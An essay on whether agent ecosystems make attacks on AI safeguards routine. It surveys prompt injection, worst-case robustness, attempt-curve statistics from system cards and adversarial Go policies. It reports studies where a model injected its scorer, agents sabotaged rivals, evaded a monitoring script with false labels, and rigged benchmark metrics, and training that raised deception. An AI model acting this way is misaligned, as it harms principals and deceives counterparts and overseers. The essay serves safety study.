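# Do interacting AI agents make adversarial attack on AI safeguards routine?

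## The claim and its background

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can act along the way by calling software tools, sending messages or making payments. Much of what an agent reads comes from outside sources, such as web pages, emails, product listings and other people's code. As companies and individuals use more agents, a growing share of this material comes from other agents, whose owners have their own goals. The claim is that these agents will, in the course of their ordinary work, produce inputs that make other AI systems' safeguards fail. If that is right, a safeguard would have to hold against intelligent opponents, not just perform well on typical inputs, to be considered sound.

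Suppose a small firm sends an agent to buy office chairs, giving it a budget, a delivery date and a company card. The agent approaches a dozen sellers, each represented by a sales agent. The buying agent's developer has never seen these sales agents and does not know which models run them or what instructions they have. One offers a discount that expires in ten minutes. Another cites a safety certificate that may not exist. A third seller's product page contains an instruction, invisible to human shoppers, for purchasing software to disregard any price ceiling. If every seller's system keeps the messages that led to sales and drops the rest, then after some thousands of conversations the surviving messages will probably include the ones that buying agents handle worst. This may happen without anyone at the sellers deciding to attack anything.

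Parts of this already exist. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, takes the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want agents to buy things for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long experiment from December 2025, the company's Claude models bought, sold and haggled on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they closed 186 deals for real goods, including a snowboard and a plastic bag full of ping-pong balls. Anthropic was struck by how well the experiment went, but this was an unusually friendly market, since every agent was a Claude model and every owner worked for the same company. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a less friendly market, in which assistant agents with food requests deal with agents that represent restaurants, and tests how far psychological persuasion, fake credentials and planted instructions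 distort the outcome. It measures how well buyers resist such tactics, but not whether sellers' agents would arrive at them unprompted.

### Terms

The firm in the example is the agent's principal, the person or organization whose instructions the agent should follow. The buying agent and the sales agents belong to an agent ecosystem, which consists of many agents with different owners and goals that affect one another in a shared market, codebase or platform. A team of agents that one company runs for one purpose is not an ecosystem in this sense, though it can join one.

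A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI system's behavior within bounds. Some safeguards are in the model itself, such as its tendency to refuse certain requests or the values its developer tried to instill in training. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that screens incoming text or a payment system that enforces a spending limit whatever the agent decides.

The hidden line on the product page is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make the agent follow someone other than its principal. This can work because a language model receives both its principal's orders and a stranger's product page as text, and has to work out which parts count as orders.

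Adversarial optimization is a process that selects inputs because they make another system fail, whether or not anyone intends harm. A hostile input is an input selected this way. In the example, the sellers' selection of messages becomes adversarial when a message does well because it gets the buying agent to overlook its budget or accept a false certificate as genuine. A seller who cuts the price will also close more deals, but this isn't adversarial because the buying agent hasn't failed.

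### Where the claim comes from

The way of thinking behind the claim is older than AI agents. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008), a security specialist, recalled opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card to send in with an address. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Several readers commented that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave what seems to be the right answer, that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose.

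Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critics answered that alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on its principal's values and intentions, has no opponent.

From 2025 onward, two long reports described deployments that could make attacks on AI safeguards routine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely. Hammond and colleagues expect interaction among agents to become common, partly because agents that act and adapt on their own will outcompete systems that wait for a human. Each agent then gives attackers a new way to reach the person it acts for; they call agents "vulnerable extensions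 of their principals". They also point out that developers who try to break their own models before release usually imagine a malicious human user, not another agent. There could be large financial or political advantages, they write, in deploying agents that can exploit other agents, for instance by learning an opponent's weaknesses over repeated dealings.

These were forecasts, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the work, acknowledged in its February 2025 summary, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. But Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether a model would attack another model without instructions to do so. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat, an old and small model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how prompt injections can manipulate language models. Then they asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly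 as possible. When the model had been told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to subvert the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained a score of 1000 on a scale that ended at 10. When asked for low scores instead, it adapted the attack and got −1000, although none of its training examples had shown that. It never tried to subvert the scoring when it expected human judges. Nobody told the model to attack, so the result is some evidence that a model can do so unprompted. But the training documents had nearly spelled out the attack (one sample phrase told the reader to ignore its instructions and output 1000), so the experiment is evidence that a model will pick up a known attack and use it on a suitable target, but not that a model would invent one.

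Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues go further in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025, revised April 2026). Their main prediction is that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system, and that the trouble may be hard to see even for someone who reads every message the agents exchange. In one of their examples, a person splits a harmful job between two models. Claude 3 Opus, the more capable and cautious model, gets the parts that look innocent, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model without working refusals, gets the rest. Together they produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, against less than 3% for either model alone. This danger differs somewhat from the one in the chair example, because Claude 3 Opus received only requests it had no reason to refuse, rather than input that broke its refusals.

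Security analysis traditionally starts from a person with a motive. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that hostile behavior may also come from what an agent has learned or from a badly chosen reward, and that there are mixed cases in which a human sets a broad goal and the agent picks the means. The damage may look the same in each case, but the remedy differs, because blocking a bad user does not fix an agent whose training rewarded it for cheating its counterparts.

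Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed in practice. The claim that attack becomes routine is therefore stronger than either prediction, since an attack can be possible, and even profitable, but still rare. They also leave the alignment of single systems outside their scope, so anyone who wants to extend the claim from safeguards in general to alignment needs a separate argument for that step.

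### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Exposure: agents receive much of their input from agents that their developers do not control.
2. Pressure: some process selects part of that input for making the recipient fail.
3. Reach: the selection finds failures that ordinary use would not bring to light.
4. Stakes: those failures cost too much for a low average rate of failure to make up for them.

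Conclusion: safeguards must hold against intelligent opponents, and good results on typical inputs do not show that they will.

Under the second premise, competition counts as pressure only if the winning text wins by leading the buyer into a mistake. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents offer software tools to buyer agents, which see only a random code name and a description for each tool. Prices are equal and vendor names are hidden, so sellers can compete only through the wording of their descriptions. According to the study's title, the sellers distort the market through "spontaneous generative engine optimization", which means wording text so that AI systems will pick it. Any market that rewards being picked will push sellers toward such wording, so the wording alone does not establish the pressure the premise requires.

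All four premises are necessary, and the easiest way to see it is to take them away one at a time.

Suppose first that exposure is false, so that agents deal only with counterparts their developers have approved, as in Anthropic's office market, or cannot get into the shops at all. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, and other retailers disagree about how far to admit them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Many hostile messages might then circulate without reaching an agent that matters. Human users would still try to break chatbots, but that is an older problem that developers already test for, and it does not arise from the presence of other agents.

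Without adversarial pressure, agents would still fail when they met a lot of unfamiliar input, even if none of it was designed to exploit their weak points. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, then put them on the same simulated road. The pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training, although neither model was working against the other. A developer can deal with this sort of failure by testing on a wider range of inputs, because the failure rate in a realistic test is a fair guide to the rate in use.

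Sellers could also search hard for weaknesses and find only those that ordinary customers would eventually have found by accident. In that case, exposure and pressure hold but reach fails. Known failures would become more frequent because sellers are rewarded for causing them, and a developer who relied on figures from non-adversarial use would underestimate the rate. But the list of failures would stay the same, so the developer would only need to fix everything on it.

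The last premise concerns the stakes. Suppose hostile agents find failures that no tester saw, and each one costs the firm forty dollars on a chair. The firm would treat these failures as shops treat theft, by taking some precautions, counting the losses and raising prices to cover the rest. The other premises would still matter somewhat, because the firm would want to know its losses under attack, which may be far higher than on a quiet day. But it would have no reason to insist on a safeguard that never fails.

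All four premises also have to be true of the same agents. A shopping agent with a fifty-dollar limit may talk to strangers all day, while an agent that can change a bank's payment software may read only what the bank's own staff have written. The exposure premise then holds for the shopping agent and the stakes premise for the banking agent, but the argument works for neither. Evidence that agents in general meet hostile input and that some agents could do great harm does not establish the conclusion unless the two groups overlap.

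The conclusion is also only about what safeguards would need to do, and there may be no way to build one that does it. A developer who can't build one can still try to make one of the premises false, for example by letting the agent deal only with known counterparts or by capping what it may spend. The firm could require its agent to ask a person before each purchase, but would then have to decide whether the agent still saves enough time to be worth running.

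## Average-case and worst-case robustness

A developer can measure the chair-buying agent's average loss on ordinary sales messages by running it on ten thousand of them. But a seller who wants to cheat the agent needs only one message that works, so an agent with a very low average loss can still do terribly in the worst case.

Write L(x) for the loss when a system receives input x, that is, the cost of whatever it does next. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so one input can lead to different outputs. L(x) is then the average cost over those outputs.) Let D be a distribution of inputs, such as the messages that sellers sent to buying agents last month. The average-case loss is the expected value

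A(D) = E[L(x)], where x comes from D.

In the worst case an opponent takes the place of D. The opponent has a budget B, which covers everything that limits it: attempts, computing power, time, knowledge of the target, and the kinds of input it may send. Let S(B) be the set of inputs that the opponent can find and deliver within that budget. The worst-case loss is

W(B) = the maximum of L(x) over every x in S(B).

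A system has average-case robustness if A(D) is low, and worst-case robustness if W(B) stays below whatever level counts as serious. The word "find" matters because any seller can type any thousand-character message, but few could find the handful that do the damage.

Real systems receive many inputs, which calls for a measure in between, the expected worst result in N draws:

M(N) = E[the largest of L(x1), ..., L(xN)], where each x comes independently from D.

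For N = 1 this equals A(D). As N grows, M(N) climbs toward the highest loss that D can produce, although nobody is searching for it. (Learning theorists have a further measure, the regret bound, which limits the total loss over a long run relative to a benchmark strategy, even if an opponent picks the inputs.)

Suppose one sales message in 10,000 makes the buying agent overpay by $1,000, and the rest do no harm. The average loss is ten cents a message. Over 10,000 messages, there is a 63% chance that at least one is harmful, so the expected largest loss from a single message is about $632. But a seller who knows the harmful message can send it first, costing the firm $1,000, and send it again the next day. The ten-cent average no longer predicts the firm's losses, because it was calculated when harmful messages were rare.

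The premise of reach is that selection finds failures that ordinary use would not reveal. For this to hold, W(B) must be well above M(N) even when N is all the traffic the system will ever get. The overpayment example doesn't meet this condition, because 100,000 ordinary messages would almost certainly have revealed the same failure.

### The worst of many draws

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day, so a developer has to forecast M(N) from a much smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for doing this. It starts from the observation that a model that refuses a question nearly every time may still answer it once in many thousands of tries. A question's elicitation probability is the share of the model's outputs that show the unwanted behavior. A tester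 who asks a hundred questions once each may see only refusals, even though one of those questions could have an elicitation probability a thousand times higher than the others.

At deployment these small probabilities add up. If question i has elicitation probability p(i), and each of N questions comes up once, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × ... × (1 − p(N)).

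Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the probability that at least one question in a batch produces a dangerous output. If each of a million questions has a one-in-200,000 chance of producing a dangerous recipe, the aggregate risk is above 99%. Their other main measure, worst-query risk, is the chance of a dangerous output from the question most likely to produce one, which is roughly the strength of the best attack in the batch.

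The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as floods and record temperatures. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They plot each score against the logarithm of its rarity, which is the number of questions one would have to draw to expect a score that high. If the distribution has a Gumbel-type tail, the points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives the score of a one-in-100,000 question from a test of only a thousand.

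Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore multiplies −log p by about the same factor. In an invented example, the one-in-100 question has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 question has one of 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the one-in-10,000 question will elicit a failure about once in 460 tries and the one-in-100,000 question about once in 60. A developer who had asked a thousand questions once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

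Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test questions to forecast how risky the worst question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its tail. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-fifty risk before release.

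The questions in this experiment were attacks that another model wrote to extract the recipes, but an average over attacks still does not measure worst-case robustness. The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions and that attackers do not adapt. They can therefore describe many people who each make one attempt, but they give no estimate for someone who reads the reply and tries again.

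### Failures that chance never reaches

In Yudkowsky's dialogue on security mindset, written for MIRI, a security professional gives an example in which the gap between M(N) and W(B) is about as large as it can be. A system reads one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, make the system misbehave.

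The chance that a random input is bad is nevertheless 10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300. At a billion random inputs per second, the first failure would take about 10^2291 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if one failure cost a thousand trillion dollars, the average loss per input would be a negligible 10^−2285 dollars.

A search may still find a bad input, even if only one exists, when the system's responses reveal partial progress. Suppose the only bad input is a particular string of 1,000 bytes, and the system responds very slightly more slowly for each leading byte that is correct. An attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the one with the slowest response, and moves on to the second. Finding the whole string takes at most 256,000 tries, or about a quarter of a millisecond at a billion tries per second. Without the timing clue, the attacker would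 have to guess among 256^1,000 possible strings, which is far too many to search.

So the rarity of bad inputs protects a system only if attackers can't tell a near miss from any other miss. Well-designed password systems aim for this. They store only a one-way hash of the password, a scrambled version that is impractical to reverse, and a guess that is wrong by one letter produces a very different hash. In a language model, a near miss can show up as a higher elicitation probability, which developers can also use to forecast rare failures. An attack that raises this probability from 10^−6 to 10^−4 still meets refusals almost every time, but an attacker who can see the probabilities the model assigns to words can detect the improvement and use it to guide further changes.

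In MIRI's dialogue, the professional adds that it doesn't matter how much smarter the attacker is than the designer if the system has no bad inputs. When bad inputs do exist, any process that favors them is dangerous, even without a clever attacker. The chair example includes such a process, because the sellers keep only the messages that sold.

The example is unrealistic because nobody sends random bytes. Nearly all of the 10^2400 inputs are gibberish, and people write within the tiny portion that makes sense. Users will run into the bad inputs every week if those inputs lie in that portion, and otherwise never will. Language models fail on ordinary requests often enough that 10^−2300 cannot be near the true failure rate for any of them. The example still shows that a system can behave excellently on average and have a failure that someone could find. People have to search a given system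 to learn whether it has one.

### Attempt curves

Developers who do look usually report how the chance of a break grows with the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 1%, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. This formula is the usual reason for distrusting a low failure rate per attempt. Measured success rates rise more slowly than it predicts, but the cause is less reassuring than the slower rise suggests.

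The figures below come from system cards, in which developers report their tests of new models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a static test, with a fixed set of 1,130 prompt injections across 28 scenarios, which the security company Gray Swan had collected from a public competition. It also ran tests with stronger attackers, including Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks on the scenarios being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an earlier version of the Shade tests. In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface. All the Claude figures are for models that reason at length before acting and have no extra safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have had extra safeguards, because Anthropic accessed it through OpenAI's public service.

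| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Scenarios broken, as reported | Prediction if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, static test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, static test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, static test | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser use | 3.70% | 10 | 8.5% (11 of 129) | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |
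| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

Every reported value is below the prediction. Rounding could explain most of the difference in the first row, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after fifteen attempts, but it can't explain the differences in the other rows.

The sixth row shows why. Anthropic gave the attacker 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and about 15 succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, the successes would have been spread across about nine of them.

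In general, let p(s) be the chance of success per attempt in scenario s. The reported curve averages over scenarios:

1 − average of (1 − p(s))^N.

By Jensen's inequality, the reported curve can never exceed the prediction that uses the average of p(s), because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p (its graph curves upward). The two agree only if every scenario is equally risky, and the more unequal the risks are, the further the reported curve falls below the prediction. An opponent who can choose the weakest scenario has a 1 − (1 − p(max))^N chance of a break within N attempts, where p(max) is the success rate per attempt in that scenario. For Opus 5 using a computer, if attempts in the weakest scenario kept succeeding 7.5% of the time, the chance of a break would be 69% after 15 attempts and 99% after 60. In each of the other scenarios, 200 attempts did not produce a break.

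When a model's vulnerability is concentrated in a few settings, it looks better in the averaged curve but is more exposed to an attacker who knows which settings to target. The results for browser use are even more uneven. Opus 5 resisted all ten attempts in 118 of the 129 environments, but in the other eleven, more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

The Opus 4.6 figure fits the same explanation. Breaking 11 of 14 scenarios would give a rate of 78.6%, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later test of the same kind. If the other three scenarios resisted every attack, the attacker's average success rate in the 11 was about 23% per attempt, and 200 attempts were more than it needed.

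A model can also resist more attacks on average without becoming harder to break through repeated attempts. On that computer-use test, Anthropic found that individual attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6, but after 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios for both models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate per attempt was 19.0% without extended reasoning and 41.8% with it, and after 200 attempts the figure was 92.9% for both versions. The single-attempt rates alone would therefore have made Sonnet 4.5 seem about twice as safe without extended reasoning. The test has so few scenarios that each counts for about seven percentage points, so the equal figures could conceal small differences.

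Unequal scenarios are probably only part of the explanation. The curve would also be higher if the attacker learned from its failures, and lower if it kept rewording the same bad idea, since each further attempt would then add little. The published totals aren't detailed enough to separate these effects, but in the computer-use test of Opus 5, a single scenario accounts for every success, so unequal scenarios explain most of that result.

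It is also risky to assume that layers of defense fail independently. The professional in MIRI's dialogue mocks a programmer who protects a password file with seven keys in seven hiding places. An attacker who has read the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will get the other five the same way. Some of Anthropic's results look a little like this. Its probes, a second layer that inspects incoming material for planted instructions, helped a good deal on average, cutting the number of coding scenarios in which Opus 5 failed from 13 to 4. But when Opus 5 used a computer without extended reasoning, the probes gave no visible protection in the one scenario where the model was already weak. The attacker succeeded 11 times without the probes and 12 times with them.

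Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and can't practice on it, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. These are good reasons to expect attacks to succeed less often in use, but they apply less to a seller in an agent market than to an intruder. A product description that fails to sway a buying agent looks like any other description that failed to sell, and the seller may be able to try another at almost no cost.

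### What happened to the Go programs

Go-playing AI is the clearest known example of a system with excellent average-case performance and poor worst-case performance. The rules determine who won, so a loss is indisputably a failure, and it can't be blamed on invalid input because every move is legal.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. KataGo, a free program that anyone can download, later became far stronger than any human, as measured by average results against normal opponents.

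In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues then looked for an abnormal opponent by freezing a copy of KataGo and training a second program solely to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won without playing good Go, and an early version lost to a human amateur. Its most effective trick was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo played on as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur on the research team learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

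This is more surprising because KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, so in every training game it faced an opponent trying to win. That opponent presumably had the same blind spot and so had no reason to attack it. KataGo's skill against strong opponents was still a form of average-case performance, which did not guarantee robustness in the worst case.

To repair this weakness, KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old ring, so the defended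 programs had learned to recognize particular versions of the attack but not the general danger.

A(D) was very low, and M(N) stayed low over a very large number of ordinary games, but W(B) was close to certain defeat. B was large, however, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and their own copy of the target, which did not change while they practiced on it. A seller who meets a buying agent only through short conversations has a much smaller B, unless the agent runs on a model that the seller can download or rent. The seller can then practice in private, much as the Go researchers did.

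### Whether the worst case is a sensible standard

One may object that no learned system will ever pass a worst-case test, and that trying to pass one misdirects effort. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the best-known version of this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Many researchers at the time were studying how to fool image classifiers with changes too small for a person to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to keep their changes invisible and found hardly any. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

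They also pointed out that an attacker who can submit any picture does not need clever methods. The attacker can go through ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, then submit that one. This works even against a classifier with 99.9% accuracy. Requiring that no input cause a failure therefore means requiring zero errors.

This is a sound argument against a standard that puts no limits on the attacker, and it is why the definition of W(B) includes a budget. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions, which make up most of what B records. Cryptographers have long worked this way. With few exceptions, they promise only that breaking a cipher would take more computing than any plausible attacker has. An agent's developer could make the same kind of promise, for instance that a seller limited to 200 messages and with no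 access to the model cannot get the agent to exceed its price ceiling.

Such a promise is harder to back up for a language model than for a cipher, because a budget in attempts leaves out the attacker's skill. On Anthropic's older computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning succeeded in 0% of scenarios, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios with the same number of attempts. Attackers who use AI will also improve as AI does. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's tests of cyber skill. A developer who states a budget in dollars or attempts therefore has to revise it as the same money buys a better attacker.

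When many agents interact, it is also unclear whose attempts should count toward an attacker's budget. A thousand sellers with 15 attempts each are a thousand weak attackers if they share nothing, but they come closer to a single attacker with 15,000 attempts if they copy whatever message worked for a competitor.

A clean test result cannot prove worst-case robustness. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in all 129 of Anthropic's browser environments. By a standard rule of thumb, zero failures in 129 independent cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. That estimate applies only to similar environments and attackers of the same strength. A single successful attack refutes a worst-case claim, but a test that finds none supports the claim only to the extent that the testers searched at least as hard as real attackers will.

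For some simple properties, a developer can guarantee robustness against every input without assuming any limit on the attacker's budget. If the bank refuses any charge above $2,000 on the firm's card, no message can make the agent spend more than that in one purchase, however clever the sellers are. MIRI's dialogue recommends this kind of solution because it removes the assumption that the agent will resist persuasion. The guarantee still depends on the bank's software, and it doesn't stop the agent from spending $1,900 on chairs the firm doesn't want. A limit on the size of a charge is easy to write into a payment system, but nobody knows how to write a rule that blocks purchases the firm would regret. For those, the firm has to rely on the model's own judgment, and the worst case of that judgment can only be estimated by attacking the model.

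## How agents come to optimize against one another

A weakness in a buying agent does its owner little harm until some sender has a reason to exploit it. Sellers may not want to, may never learn which messages work, or may earn more by selling good products cheaply. Agents face adversarial pressure only if some process selects messages because they make recipients fail, and many messages that lead to bad outcomes arise without such a process.

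### A counterfactual test

An input is adversarially optimized if the process producing it would have produced something else had the recipient not been liable to fail.

To apply this to the chair-buying agent, we can compare it with a corrected twin that has the same budget, taste in chairs and information, but never treats a product page as an instruction, never lets a countdown override the price ceiling, and never accepts a certificate it can't check. If a seller's process would settle on a hidden instruction for the real agent but a plain price list for the twin, the real agent's weaknesses affected the selection. They had no part in it if the process would settle on the same message for both agents.

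The test depends on the process behind a message, so nobody can apply it by reading the text alone. "Only three left" is ordinary information when a stock system prints it, but a hostile input when a seller keeps it because agents that read it stop comparing offers. The process also needs a way to detect the weakness, such as sales figures, a training reward or general knowledge of how language models behave. A seller without one can still send a harmful message, but only by chance.

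As stated, the test is too broad because it also covers inputs meant to help an agent avoid mistakes. Suppose buying agents often misread prices in pictures, so a considerate seller types the prices out. That seller meets the test, because they would have done something else for an agent that never misread anything. The test therefore needs a further condition, that the process selects the input because of the failure it causes. Unlike the considerate seller, a seller who puts the delivery charge in a picture because agents overlook it there meets this condition.

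Here, a buying agent fails if it breaks its principal's instructions or does something it would not have done had it weighed the available evidence properly. Paying $90 for a chair the seller would have sold for $80 is not by itself a failure, since two competent bargainers could agree on any price in that range.

### Errors, persuasion and Goodhart's law

Some false messages arise without selection. In Project Deal, an office market that Anthropic ran with Claude agents, one agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human on the internet. The other agent may have believed the story, but nothing suggests that Claude said it for that reason.

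Users can also make a system collapse without attacking it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The unamended test would count this flood as hostile, because the agents would have sent far fewer requests if there had been room for everyone. The further condition excludes it, because the agents were trying to get slots and gained nothing from the collapse.

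Honest persuasion easily passes this test. A seller who mentions a real ten-year warranty because buyers care about warranties would also mention it to the corrected twin, who cares about warranties too.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it, is harder to separate from hostile selection. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four versions in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Suppose the buying agent scores every offer and takes the highest. The score is partly luck, so the winner among a hundred honest offers will probably disappoint somewhat (the regressional version). A score that rewards light chairs may work well in the normal range and then pick one so light that it breaks (extremal). If good chairs tend to come with long manuals, the agent may ask a seller for a longer manual and get the same chair with more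 pages (causal). In these three versions, the buyer's own way of choosing causes the problem, and every seller could be honest.

In the adversarial version, sellers have their own goals and learn what raises the score. A buyer who knows how much luck affects the scores can discount for it, and the discount will keep working. A correction for scheming sellers is less reliable, because they can study the corrected score and learn how to raise that too.

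### Attacks that someone orders

The simplest source of pressure is a principal who tells an agent to attack. A wholesaler might tell its sales agent to get buyers' agents to reveal the most they can pay. This order meets the test almost by definition, because the wholesaler would not bother trying it on a buyer whose agent never revealed that limit.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* suggests how much an order like this could earn. Some of the businesses in the study used ready-made manipulations on the buyers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models gave way to prompt injection so completely that all their payments went to the manipulative businesses. These models are no longer current, but the gap between them shows that a dishonest owner's gain from ordering an injection depends on which models the buyers use, ranging from nothing in a market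 full of Sonnet 4 to a great deal in a market full of the weaker models.

Some employees in Project Deal asked Claude to be friendly in its dealings, while one told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the price sellers got or the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, which were about $26 above those of other sellers.

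People could make attacks common just by ordering agents to carry them out, as they have made spam common. But each of those campaigns starts with someone who decides to do harm. Showing that agents also produce hostile inputs during ordinary work requires identifying a cause that does not depend on anyone intending harm.

### Goals that cannot both be met

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which the principals wanted only a harmless software update. Three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real deployments and ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

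All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and turned to sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent, assigned to convert the program to Rust, planned to have its version report itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. This is a clear case of adversarial optimization, since the false label's only use was to get past that script. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its kill script a random, harmless-looking name so that a rival's search would miss it.

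Only one version of the program could be in service, so each agent could finish its task only if the others failed at theirs. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to make each other fail.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% ended in a truce, which Anthropic counted only if every agent agreed to it. In the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They removed their malicious code, asked for a human to step in, and often left written apologies.

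The 98% truce rate reflects only how the episodes ended, so it leaves out some earlier fighting. In some runs, Mythos 5 locked the other agents out before restoring their access and making peace. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how much hostile input the agents produced, but it does show that the fighting can end even when the agents' contradictory orders don't change.

Some of the peaceful agreements were also slightly rigged. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test the speed of the competing versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favor Rust, and its reasoning included a reminder not to be "seen as metric shopping." The losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had set. By the counterfactual test, this was also adversarial optimization, though much gentler, because a rival that saw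 through the choice of measures would have forced the Rust agent to propose something else.

### Training on the audience's response

Pressure can also begin in training, if a developer rewards an agent for its effect on others. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025). They had small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and a language model simulating an audience chose between competing versions. They then trained the writing models on the winning versions. The writing models had instructions to remain truthful throughout.

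| Task | Gain after training | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

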